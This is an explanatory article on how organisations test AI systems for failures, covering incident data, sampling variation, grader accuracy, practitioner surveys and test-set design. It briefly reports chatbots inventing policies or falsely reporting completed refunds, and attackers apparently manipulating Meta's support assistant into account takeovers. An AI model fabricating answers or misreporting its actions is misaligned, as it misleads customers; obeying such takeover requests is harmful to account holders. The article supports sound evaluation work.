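# How developers and deployers test AI models for failures

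## What counts as a failure, who tests and when

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence test it by running it on chosen inputs and deciding whether each output is acceptable, and they keep monitoring it once people depend on it. Much of this differs from testing other software, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and because the firm responsible for the output has often never seen the model's internals. Companies that train models test them before release, and the firms, hospitals and public bodies that use those models test what they have built or bought. Outside evaluators also do some of the testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes how nine countries and the European Union now develop testing methods together.

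*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI failure as an instance in which an AI component produces "unintended, incorrect, or unsafe behaviour" that results in immediate technical harm. The definition includes accidental mistakes and weaknesses that an attacker exploits on purpose, but excludes indirect harms such as carbon emissions. Testers also count such behaviour as a failure when it causes no harm, because they aim to catch wrong answers before release.

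### What goes wrong in practice

Gao and colleagues also counted real cases. On 13 January 2025 they downloaded all 874 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms from AI systems in use. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) had presented the database as a counterpart to aviation's accident records, arguing that companies without such a record keep repeating the same mistakes. Two researchers independently gave each incident one or more labels. After two rounds of 50 incidents they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then labelled the rest, settling disagreements as they went.

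| Class of failure | Example | Incidents | Share of 874 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor reliability or robustness | A self-driving car runs a red light | 440 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | A chatbot produces offensive or violent text | 283 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | An employer lets software dismiss staff with no human check | 270 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | A user tricks the software into producing harmful content | 242 | 27.7% |

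The shares add up to more than 100% because one incident can fall in several classes. In 15.1% of incidents, an unreliable system was also doing a job it was not designed for. A tester who checks only whether answers are correct will miss a good deal of what goes wrong, because much of it starts with how people use the answers.

These figures are shares of reported incidents, so they are a poor guide to how often AI fails. Leaks of private data make up only 2.1% of the total, which Gao and colleagues attribute to the database's user-facing nature, since outsiders rarely see a data problem. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) also names reporting bias as a main limit of such collections. Of the incidents, 43.0% involved computer vision and 38.1% involved language, so chatbots do not account for most of them.

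The database has grown quickly since then. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. But Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns against treating clusters of entries as a measure of how often incidents happen. One batch contains many cases from Kosovo because Atherton searched the local press for them. The largest group in that batch, 27 of 148 entries, concerns scams and impersonation. Many of those don't fit the definition of failure well, because the tool did what its user wanted, as when a cloned voice fools a parent.

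### The model and the system around it

Suppose an online shop wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about orders and refunds. The shop rents a language model from an AI company, its supplier, instead of training one, and sends each customer's question to the supplier's computers. The model is the trained network that the supplier runs. The system is everything the customer deals with: the model, the shop's written instructions, the policy documents that the software looks up, the tool that issues refunds, the filters on inputs and outputs, and the users.

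A developer trains a model or builds a product on one. A deployer puts an AI system to use in its own work or offers it to its own customers. The supplier is a developer. The shop is both, since it built the assistant and offers it to the public. If it had bought a finished assistant from a third firm, it would be only a deployer and would be able to see even less of the assistant's components.

The same weakness can cause different failures in a model and in a system built on it. In a bare model, a hallucination (a fluent, false output) might be an invented historical fact, according to Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026). In a customer-service chatbot, it might be an invented refund policy. If the system can act, it might issue a wrong refund or falsely report that a refund has gone through. A system can also fail without any change to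 the model. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), the version of the Grok chatbot on X ran with altered instructions three times in 2025, which its maker blamed twice on rogue employees and once on a bad update. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations* also distinguishes evaluations of a model's outputs alone from evaluations of its effects in use. Most current work evaluates models, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, although an application has more places where something can break.

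The supplier can inspect the training data, test the model on thousands of subjects and compare a new version with the old one. But it does not know that the shop accepts returns for 30 days, so its tests won't catch the error if the assistant tells a customer 60. They would also miss an outdated policy document or a refund tool that pays twice. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) makes the general point that a provider's evaluation cannot anticipate the requirements of each application.

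The shop can see all of that because it has the policies, order records, conversation logs and complaints. It can't see the training data or the model's workings, so it depends on whatever documentation the supplier publishes. The 86 practitioners in Gao and colleagues' survey rated this among their biggest difficulties. The shop can detect a bias that the model picked up in training only by looking for a pattern across many answers. Both the shop and the supplier miss some failures. For example, a customer who believes a wrong answer and gives up a valid claim may never write in.

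In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, booking flights after a grandmother's death, read in a reply from Air Canada's chatbot that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. The reply linked to an airline web page that ruled out claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable and awarded C$650.88 in damages, rejecting its argument that it was not responsible for the chatbot's information. Air Canada never disclosed what kind of chatbot it was, so the case may not involve a language model. Still, a test that compared the chatbot's replies with the linked page would have found the conflict.

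The second case does involve an AI-generated reply. In April 2025, customers of the coding tool Cursor were logged out when they switched devices, and a support bot signing as "Sam" blamed a new login policy that did not exist. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the company learned of the error after customers posted the reply on public forums, and that some customers cancelled. By July 2026, courts, regulators and insurers were making businesses that deploy chatbots pay for invented answers, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). These businesses have less insight into the model than its developer does.

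### Why ordinary software tests fall short

A programmer tests a refund calculator by entering a price and a date and checking that the result is correct. The code will give the same result for the same inputs tomorrow, so the programmer doesn't need to repeat the test until someone edits the code.

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each possible next token $i$ it computes a score $z_i$, and the software then draws a token at random with probability

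$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting. Take two candidate tokens with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the first comes up 73% of the time, at 0.5 it comes up 88% of the time, and close to 0 it comes up almost always. If the two tokens are "yes" and "no", the rest of the reply follows from the draw.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not end the variation in practice, though in theory it should. Chauvin and colleagues explain that suppliers process many customers' requests in one batch, and the other requests in the batch slightly shift the scores. Successive requests may also go to different hardware. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of a large model at temperature 0 gave 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical when the lab used software whose arithmetic does not depend on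 the batch. The amount of variation differs between models. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs with GPT-4o mini at temperature 0, and in about 9% with a small Llama model. At temperature 0.7, nearly every run gave a new answer.

A model's answers can vary in wording without varying in quality. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), three runs of the same task on GPT-5, which does not let users set the temperature, differed in detail, but the success rate stayed close to 96%. When correctness does vary, a single pass is weak evidence. If a model answers a refund question wrongly 5% of the time, ten trials will all come out right with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, and a tester would need 59 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Testing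 at temperature 0 does not solve this problem, and Miller, whom *GYROval* cites, cautions against it. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time under normal sampling, it will give the right answer almost every time at temperature 0, and the tester will record a success even though two in five customers would get the wrong answer.

Comparing an output with one expected answer is also unreliable because correct answers can be worded differently and a wrong answer can closely resemble a correct one. "You have 30 days from delivery" and "You can send it back until 14 March" may both be right, while "You have 30 days from the order date" is nearly identical to the first and wrong. A person or program therefore has to judge the meaning.

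The supplier may also change the model without telling anyone. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant that for months lists non-stop flights first, as instructed. After an unannounced update, it sometimes ignores the instruction. The software raises no error, and customers get worse answers for weeks before anyone finds the pattern.

To measure how common such changes are, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a given model) run by 10 providers. They recorded the probabilities returned for the first token of the reply, and flagged a change when these differed sharply from the endpoint's earlier ones. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. None occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, while 34 of the 37 affected open-weight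 models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and host. No provider confirmed a particular change, though one replied that it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it works only where the provider returns probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large gateway did so. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) later described a method that needs only the output. Because of such changes, a test the shop passed in March is weak evidence that it would pass in June, even if the shop has altered nothing.

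### The order of the work

Singapore AISI sets out a sequence that runs from identifying risks to monitoring after release. With deliberate attack and gradual release put in their places, the shop's work goes like this:

1. Choose what to test, by a risk assessment: what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much it would cost. A false promise of a refund matters more than a clumsy greeting. Few of the developers whom Gao and colleagues interviewed started here.
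2. Build the cases. The product is a test set, a fixed collection of inputs with a way to decide whether each output is acceptable. Benchmarks, the shared test sets that people use to compare models, help less than one might expect. In a pilot that paired 17 deployers with 16 testing firms, participants mostly used data specific to their own application, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025).
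3. Grade the outputs with fixed rules, human reviewers or an AI judge, which is a language model that grades another model's outputs.
4. Attack the system. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make it fail. The need is plain from Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*, which reports that attackers apparently took over Instagram accounts by asking the support assistant to change the email address and then requesting a new password.
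5. Release in steps. The shop reruns its earlier cases after every change (regression tests), then opens the assistant to a small share of customers before the rest (staged rollout).
6. Monitor. Up to this point the shop has mostly done offline evaluation, on stored cases. Now it adds online evaluation, which grades outputs from live use, and it reads complaints and watches for drift, a change over time in the inputs, the model or the surroundings that alters performance.

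The sequence repeats, because each failure found in live use can become a new case in the test set. A deployer that buys a finished assistant joins late, but it can still test the product on its own data, a check known as local validation.

### Measuring the check itself

Graders and monitors make mistakes too, so testers need to know how far to trust them. Suppose the shop has an automatic check that flags suspicious replies. To test it, staff read 1,000 replies (an invented number) themselves and compare their verdicts with the check's flags.

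| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Good replies | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real failures that the check flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of good outputs that it passes (855 of 950, or 90%). Precision is the share of flags that are real failures (40 of 135, or about 30%). The check seems accurate on the first two measures, but it sends staff more than two false alarms for every real failure it flags.

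Precision also depends on how rare failures are. If the shop improves its assistant until only 10 replies in 1,000 are wrong, the same check will flag 8 of those and 99 good ones, so precision drops to about 7%. Which measure matters more depends on the consequences of each kind of error. The shop will want high sensitivity, and accept the false alarms, if a missed failure means it pays out money by mistake, but it will care more about precision if every flag blocks a reply to a customer.

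In live use the shop will usually read only the replies that the check flags. It can then measure the check's precision with little effort, but not its sensitivity, because the missed failures are in the replies that nobody reads. In the table, 10 of the 865 unflagged replies are failures, so a reviewer who read 100 unflagged replies at random would expect to find about one.

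## How widely each method is used

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that teams running AI agents have people check outputs more often than they use AI judges or fixed rules. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task. The survey ran from July to October 2025 and received 306 responses from people who build agents, 86 of them about a system in production or on trial with real users. Only 31 respondents said how they check such a system. Of these, 74% used people, 52% AI judges and 42% rules. The researchers also interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed systems, and 75% of those teams had no test set.

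Two other studies asked similar questions. Gao and colleagues surveyed 86 practitioners about how often they follow each practice (the match with Pan's 86 systems is a coincidence). In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) questioned 27 companies with AI products and used the answers to argue for the benchmark they introduce.

The remaining surveys come from companies that sell testing. LangChain, which published *State of Agent Engineering*, makes LangSmith, software that evaluates agents. Applause, which published *State of Digital Quality in AI 2025* (2025) and its successor, *The State of Digital Quality in Testing AI 2026* (2026), sells testing done by people. HackerOne (2026), which surveyed security leaders at large firms, sells red teaming and runs bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report security flaws). Galileo, whose survey Wells reports in *The State of AI Evaluations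 in 2026*, sells an evaluation platform.

| Method | Share | Sample | Date | Source | Sponsor's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People check or grade outputs | 74% | 31 builders of deployed agents | Jul–Oct 2025 | Pan and colleagues | Academic, with gifts from industry |
| | 59.8% | Those of 1,340 respondents who evaluate | Nov–Dec 2025 | LangChain | Sells evaluation software |
| | 61% | 1,215 software and AI professionals | Feb–Mar 2026 | Applause | Sells testing by people |
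| AI judge | 52% | 31 builders of deployed agents | Jul–Oct 2025 | Pan and colleagues | As above |
| | 53.3% | Those of 1,340 respondents who evaluate | Nov–Dec 2025 | LangChain | As above |
| | 33% | 1,215 software and AI professionals | Feb–Mar 2026 | Applause | As above |
| | 67% | Over 500 practitioners | Not given | Wells | Galileo sells evaluation software |
| Fixed rules | 42% | 31 builders of deployed agents | Jul–Oct 2025 | Pan and colleagues | As above |
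| Test set of any kind | 25% | 20 teams interviewed | Apr–Nov 2025 | Pan and colleagues | As above |
| Offline evaluation on test sets | 52.4% | 1,340 respondents | Nov–Dec 2025 | LangChain | As above |
| Structured test set with automated pipeline | 11.1% | 27 companies | Dec 2025–Jan 2026 | Lu and colleagues | Supports their own benchmark |
| Online evaluation | 37.3% | 1,340 respondents | Nov–Dec 2025 | LangChain | As above |
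| Red teaming by people | 39% | 1,215 software and AI professionals | Feb–Mar 2026 | Applause | As above |
| Automated red teaming | 23% | 1,215 software and AI professionals | Feb–Mar 2026 | Applause | As above |
| Formal security tests on most AI systems | 66% | 303 security leaders | Jan–Feb 2026 | HackerOne | Sells security testing |
| No evaluation | 29.5% | 1,340 respondents | Nov–Dec 2025 | LangChain | As above |

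### People and AI judges

The 74% in Pan's survey is 23 people out of 31. For a random sample of size $n$ and an observed share $p$, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.74\times 0.26}{31}}\approx 0.15$$

or 15 percentage points either way, so the true share could plausibly be anything from 59% to 90%. For AI judges and rules the margin is between 17 and 18 points.

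The survey also leaves some doubt about whether more builders of agents use people than AI judges. Pan and colleagues report that 12 of the 31 respondents (39%) used both, which leaves 11 who used people without an AI judge and 4 who used an AI judge without people. If the two methods were equally common among builders of agents, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. Only three more respondents used AI judges than used rules.

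The 31 respondents were also not a random sample. Pan and colleagues recruited through a summit on agents, an industry meetup, an online course and professional networks. The question about checking methods was in an optional second part of the survey, after the core questions, and just over a third of those with a deployed system answered it. People who take testing seriously may have been more willing to continue to that part.

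The 74% figure is for "human in the loop", a heading that covers several activities. Respondents ticked every method that gave them confidence in their system's outputs, and this heading included expert review, crowdsourced ratings, manual red teaming and users checking that cited sources support an answer. In the interviews, it also included approving live outputs, such as when an engineer decides whether to carry out an agent's recommended fix for a computer system. An employee at the online shop who approves each refund before it goes out would count, even if nobody had tested the assistant before release. This kind of approval does stop failures, but the shop can't use it to measure how often the assistant is wrong unless someone records the refusals, and it doesn't help the shop decide whether a new version is ready.

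Much of this approval reflects the cautious design of current agents. In the same survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person had to step in, and 52% served the organisation's own employees, who can often spot a bad answer. The 74% would probably fall if agents had more freedom, even if testing didn't change.

The 52% for AI judges is similarly broad. Pan and colleagues call the category both "LLM-as-a-judge" and "model-based evaluation", and in the questionnaire it also included other techniques, such as asking a model the same question several times and comparing its answers. The share of respondents who actually used an AI judge may be lower. In the interviews, every team that used an AI judge also had people review outputs. At two of them, the judge gave each response a confidence score, and experts received the low-scoring responses plus a random sample of the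 high-scoring ones, so that they could find failures the judge had missed. Another team used no automated checks and adjusted its agent by hand for each client.

The vendor surveys also found that human evaluation is more common than AI judging, by margins from 6.5 percentage points at LangChain to 28 at Applause. The share of respondents using AI judges ranged from 33% to 67%. The lowest figure came from Applause, which sells testing by people, perhaps because a company tends to reach people who already work the way its product assumes. Respondents may also have interpreted the term differently. Applause's press release describes LLM-as-judge methods as several models assessing outputs in parallel, and anyone who understood the term that way would not have selected it if they used only one judge.

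### Test sets

Pan and colleagues report that 75% of interviewed teams "evaluate without benchmark sets". They count any curated set of tasks with expected outputs as a benchmark, so these 15 teams had no test set of their own either. These teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which two groups of users get different versions and the team compares the results. Of the five teams with a test set, one wrote it from scratch with experts' answers, and four assembled theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

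The interviewees gave practical reasons for not using a test set. Regulated fields have little public data, and two teams had spent months collecting and labelling their own. A company that adapts its agent to each client's tools and dialect can't use the same test set for every client. In insurance, a mistake may not be noticed until a claim loses money or a patient's approval is late. Coding agents are easier to test, because software can compile and run the code they write.

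In the survey, 39% of respondents had compared their agent with the software or staff it was meant to replace, and 26% said that no meaningful comparison existed. The rest had not made a comparison, so they could not say whether the agent failed more often than the software or staff.

Lu and colleagues found structured test sets with automated pipelines at only 3 of their 27 companies (11%), but this figure depends on how they asked. Each company picked a single level on a five-step scale of maturity. Seven said they had no explicit criteria for evaluation, and nine relied on a few "golden samples" (examples with agreed good answers) that someone inspects by hand. Six picked the top level, where the results of A/B tests feed back into development. These six may well have structured test sets too, but they could not report both. If all six do, the share rises to 33%. If a few golden samples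 also count as a test set, it rises to 67%.

Eight of the 27 companies were still proving a concept or running an internal pilot, so some had little to test. Three of the 27 answered yes, and with a sample that small, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 29%.

Lu and colleagues found that developers test as a side task at 19 of the companies they studied. Five have dedicated testers, and three depend entirely on what users report after release. Seventeen reported low confidence that a new model or prompt is better than the one before.

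LangChain reports a much higher figure, with 52.4% of respondents running offline evaluations on test sets. It set no minimum for what counts, so a spreadsheet of twenty questions would qualify. Of all respondents, 29.5% don't evaluate at all, compared with 22.8% of those with an agent in production. Since 57.3% of respondents have an agent in production, this implies that roughly 38% of the others don't evaluate. Online evaluation rises from 37.3% overall to 44.8% among those with an agent in production.

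Fourteen of the 16 developers Gao and colleagues interviewed said they test for failures, and ten build a test set. They use the word "test" loosely, so a survey that asked only whether they test would not distinguish between their methods. One of the 14 picked some questions at random and checked whether the answers were safe. Another scored outputs automatically and sent the low-scoring examples to people.

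Many teams do not keep a test set up to date. According to Wells, 51.7% of teams consistently write a new test after an incident, and 19.3% skip tests for behaviour they consider low-risk. Galileo sells software for writing such tests, so it benefits from making teams that don't write them look careless. The first figure is still plausible given LangChain's, since a team without a test set has nothing to add a new test to.

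### Misuse, red teaming and monitoring

Practitioners report testing more for problems with a model's behaviour than for problems with data or misuse. Gao and colleagues surveyed practitioners, who rated each practice from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 ("I prioritise this as a critical task") for each type of problem. Testing scored 3.22 for the model's behaviour, 2.95 for data and 2.94 for misuse. The differences are moderate (effect sizes of about 0.4) and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007 and 0.004). Testing was a low priority for 16% of respondents when the concern was the model's behaviour and for 27% when it was misuse. The lower priority for misuse is a weakness, because malicious use and unintended use each appeared in more than a quarter of the incidents that the same researchers labelled.

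Ensuring data quality scored 3.25 on average, following security practices 3.24 and building a test set 3.01. Collecting users' feedback had the lowest average, 2.86, and about one respondent in eight never did it. Some developers consider this outside a software engineer's job, and several open-source developers said they release their software "as is" and rarely look at what users report.

These scores come from paid volunteers on Prolific, an online platform for survey participants. Of 130 recruits, Gao and colleagues dropped 27 who lacked experience, 15 whose project descriptions did not convince them and 2 who failed attention checks. This screening makes it more likely that the remaining 86 really build AI software, though nearly half had only one or two years of experience with deep learning. An average score near 3 does not show what share of organisations test. The questionnaire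 included only practices that at least half of the 16 interviewees had mentioned, so it left out monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, which 7 had described.

In its 2026 survey, Applause found that 39% of respondents' organisations use people for red teaming and 23% use automated tools. Some rely on the original developers to find weaknesses in their own work, which Applause warns can miss critical flaws. Applause sells testing by outsiders, so it has a reason to say this, but the point is sound because a developer who never thought of an attack while building a system may not think of it while testing.

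HackerOne asked about security more widely. Stephens, in *Some CISOs Feel Prepared for AI, Some Don't*, lists the seven methods that the company put to 303 security leaders:

- red teaming by scenario, in which testers imitate a real attacker
- automated tools that try many hostile prompts
- scanning a model and its software for known weaknesses
- limits on what an agent may do
- monitoring of live use
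- security testing by an outside firm
- bug bounties or other crowdsourced testing

Limits on agents reduce the damage from failures rather than finding them, so counting them as a testing method overstates how much testing a firm does. Stephens also reports that 54% of the leaders plan to begin outside testing of their AI within a year. If they took "begin" literally, at most 46% were using it at the time. Announcing a plan in a survey takes little effort, so the figure is weak evidence of how many will go through with it.

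Figures for monitoring differ even more than those for AI judges. LangChain found that 89% of respondents had some form of observability, meaning that they record what their agents do, and 62% could inspect individual steps and tool calls. In Applause's 2026 survey, described in *Testing AI in 2026* (2026), 30.7% had people monitoring live use. The two results are compatible because storing records is much easier than reading them. A firm that records every step its agents take but never reads the records counts toward LangChain's 89%, even though it will learn of failures only from customer complaints.

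### Why the figures disagree

None of the organisers reports a random sample, so the true uncertainty is larger than any margin of error computed from the number of answers. LangChain ran a public survey for two weeks, in which 63% of respondents worked in technology and 49% at organisations with fewer than 100 people. HackerOne's respondents worked for firms with at least 250 million dollars in revenue. Lu and colleagues invited 50 companies affiliated with one start-up accelerator, and 27 replied. Applause surveyed members of uTest, its own community of testers, along with other software professionals. Professional testers are likely to know about their organisation's testing, and organisations that employ none are less likely to be represented in the survey. LangChain's large sample narrows the margin of error on its 52.4% to about 3 points, but collecting more answers from the same group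 would not make the sample more representative.

The surveys vary in how independent they are from vendors. The three academic teams do not use their surveys to sell testing products, but Pan and colleagues acknowledge gifts from Amazon, Google, IBM, SAP and other companies, and some members of the team work at IBM Research or the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The team published its full questionnaire, so readers can see what "human in the loop" includes. The vendors' reports give less detail, and readers often have to guess what respondents saw.

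Respondents may also have described their better work. Pan and colleagues asked anyone who had built several agents to choose either the one they knew best or the most developed one. They excluded prototypes and retired systems from the main results. That makes sense in a study of how successful teams work, but it removes systems that failed, perhaps for lack of testing. Such systems may be common. In Applause's 2026 survey, 44.1% of respondents said their organisation had switched off a live AI feature in the past year because it cost more than it was worth.

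LangChain's figures of 59.8% for human review and 53.3% for AI judges exclude the 29.5% of organisations that don't evaluate. Including them lowers human review to about 42% and AI judges to about 38%. The figure for AI judges is then not far above Applause's 33%, which removes much of the apparent conflict between the two surveys on that method. But the figure for human review, which had nearly matched Applause's 61%, is now well below it.

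Using a method at all is also different from using it widely. A respondent can tick "red teaming" after a single afternoon's work on one product. HackerOne instead asked what portion of a firm's AI systems undergoes formal security testing, and 66% of leaders said 61% or more. A firm that tests 6 of its 10 systems would fall just short of that range, but it would count as a user in a survey question about whether it tests at all.

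HackerOne then subtracted this 66% from the 94% of organisations that had more AI systems than a year earlier, and called the difference a "28-point AI Security Gap". The subtraction has no clear meaning, because a firm can both add systems and test most of them. A more natural measure is the share of firms that test 60% or less of their AI systems, which is how HackerOne defines the gap elsewhere. By its figures, that would be up to 34% of respondents.

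News reports can change the figures further. According to the press release, 89% of security leaders whose firms fall in the gap reported AI-related attacks or vulnerabilities in the past year. Williams (2026), in *HackerOne warns of widening AI security & testing gap*, reported on the same day that 89% of organisations lack comprehensive testing. The press release's figure measures incidents rather than a lack of testing, and it covers only a minority of firms.

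Finally, the survey questions change from year to year, which makes trends hard to establish. In 2025 Applause asked which techniques teams use to test AI products, and 41.5% of respondents chose an option that included grading prompts and responses. When it asked in the same survey how people take part in testing, 61% chose grading. For red teaming, the two questions gave 32.5% and 29.6%. In 2026 Applause asked about evaluation by people, and 61% chose that. Human grading therefore appears to have either held steady or risen by nearly 20 points, depending on which 2025 figure is used, and neither conclusion is reliable. The apparent rise in red teaming, from about 30% in 2025 to 39% for human red teaming in 2026, is also uncertain because only the 2026 list separated human from automated work.

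### Which rankings hold

Human review is more common than AI judging in all three surveys that report both, even though their samples and sponsors differ. That agreement is better evidence than any one survey, especially as LangChain, which sells software for automated evaluation, has no obvious reason to favour human review. The size of the gap is unclear. Most teams that use an AI judge seem to use human reviewers as well, at least among the agents in Pan's survey, where 12 of the 16 respondents with model-based checks did so.

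Grading outputs is more common than red teaming in both of Applause's surveys, whichever 2025 question one uses. The evidence that human red teaming is more common than automated red teaming comes from a single survey, run by a company that sells human red teaming. It is unclear whether AI judges or rules are used more, because that evidence also comes from a single survey, in which they differed by only three respondents.

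Surveys differ on whether test sets or live checks are more common. LangChain's respondents use offline evaluation more than online evaluation, and more of Gao's interviewees build test sets than monitor inputs and outputs. But three-quarters of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no test set and relied on live evidence. Part of the difference comes from what counts as a live check, since respondents may not think of A/B tests and customer complaints as "online evaluation", even though both provide evidence from live use.

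Organisations with systems in use seem to check them more than those still building theirs. LangChain's figures suggest this, and Pan and colleagues found human checks more common among deployed agents than in their full set of 47 answers, which also covered prototypes and research projects. Teams may add reviewers once customers depend on the product, or teams with reviewers may be more likely to get their products released. A survey taken at one date can't distinguish between these explanations.

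## Choosing what to test and building a test set

The shop's assistant can fail in more ways than anyone has time to test, so choosing what to test starts with the risk assessment. The people who handle complaints should help list the possible failures, because they know which mistakes lose money. Published research can add to the list. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to guidance from the US standards institute NIST, describes a check of models' full transcripts on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, and the final scores did not show this.

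### Error analysis

Error analysis finds some of the errors that nobody thought to list in advance. Someone reads a sample of traces (records of the assistant's steps, tool calls and replies) and briefly notes the first mistake in each. The first mistake matters most because it often causes the later ones, for example, when the assistant looks up the wrong order and then gets all the details wrong. They then group similar notes into types of error and count how often each type occurs. Before launch, the traces can come from a pilot in which staff play customers.

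A reader of 100 random traces has a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of an error that occurs in 3% of conversations. Traces behind complaints are worth reading too, but the shop should count them separately, since they overstate how often things go wrong. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| First error in the trace | Traces out of 100 | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stiff or repetitive reply | 14 | Slight annoyance |
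| Ignores the second of two questions | 9 | Customer has to ask again |
| States the wrong return deadline | 6 | Customer loses a valid claim, or the shop pays an invalid one |
| Quotes a withdrawn policy document | 4 | Same |
| Reports a refund that never went through | 2 | Customer waits for money that isn't coming |

The rarest error here probably needs the most test cases, and the most common one needs only a few. Some errors need almost no testing. For example, staff can delete the withdrawn document the same afternoon and write one test case to check that it stays deleted.

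### Writing the cases and fixing the answers

Real questions with the names removed are the best starting point for test cases. Each case must also include the information the assistant needs to answer, such as an order record or the current policy. Staff then vary details that could change the answer, such as the product, the number of days since delivery or a second question in the same message. If the return period is 30 days, testing days 30 and 31 is more informative than testing day 5. The set should also include cases where the assistant should refuse or pass the customer to a person, and cases for serious harms that have not yet appeared in any trace.

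Someone who knows the refund policy has to define the correct answers, preferably as conditions ("gives 30 days from delivery, promises no refund") because a good reply can take many forms. It helps if two experts do this independently. When they disagree, the policy is often unclear, and the shop has to clarify it before testing. Lu and colleagues had a similar problem when they turned the needs of seven companies into 94 test tasks, because the companies described their needs loosely and left out important constraints. The researchers therefore worked in four stages: they recruited a company, drew out its requirements, wrote them up as tasks, and revised the tasks through repeated validation.

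Wrong answer keys make test scores inaccurate. If 5 keys in 100 are wrong, a perfect assistant scores 95. Researchers at Princeton University found such errors in τ-bench. The errors made agents look overconfident, because agents were marked wrong for correct solutions they were sure of. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, nearly all agents scored better at predicting their own success.

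### Keeping some cases unseen

When staff adjust the assistant's instructions, they fit them to the cases they are looking at. *Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends three separate sets: two to five items to explore by hand, 70–80% of the items for tuning and the other 20–30% for the final result. Nobody should look at the final set during tuning. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and the tuning set can be a smaller share of a very large collection. A shop with 400 cases might hold back 100. Rewordings of one conversation have to stay in the same set, or the final set will include near-copies of cases used for tuning. If a developer pastes a failed case into the assistant's instructions as an example, that case can no longer be used as a test.

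Even a hidden test set becomes less reliable as developers reuse it to choose between versions. Suppose the shop tries 20 versions of the assistant, each with a true pass rate of 90%, and scores them all on the same 100 hidden cases. If their results vary independently, the best version will score about 95 by luck. The shop would then release it expecting a failure rate of about 5%, when the true rate is 10%.

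Each failure found later becomes a new case, which keeps the set relevant but gradually turns it into a collection of hard questions. Its average score is then a poor estimate of how the assistant performs in live use. Suppose the assistant passes 70% of the cases built from past failures and 98% of those drawn at random from ordinary traffic. If the set contains equal numbers of both, it scores 84%. But if questions like the past failures make up 5% of what customers ask, the expected live pass rate is $0.05\times 0.70+0.95\times 0.98$, or about 97%. The shop should report the two parts separately.

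### Public benchmarks, in-house sets and machine-written cases

The shop could save itself most of this work by using a public benchmark, or by having a language model write the cases.

| | Public benchmark | In-house test set | Machine-written cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low, since the questions and answers exist | High, mostly experts' time | Low per case, plus the time to check them |
| Relevance | Usually low for one shop's policies | High if it comes from real traces | Depends on the examples and policies the model receives |
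| Leakage into training data | Likely once the questions are online | Unlikely while the shop keeps them private | Unlikely for new cases, though they may resemble familiar text |
| Saturation | Often fast, because developers compete on it | Slower if the shop keeps adding failures | Fast if the model writes only easy cases |

The research group Epoch AI has compared the first two approaches. Its *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, on which Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave both models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard for employees. Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%, despite their similar index scores. None of the six models tested met the standard.

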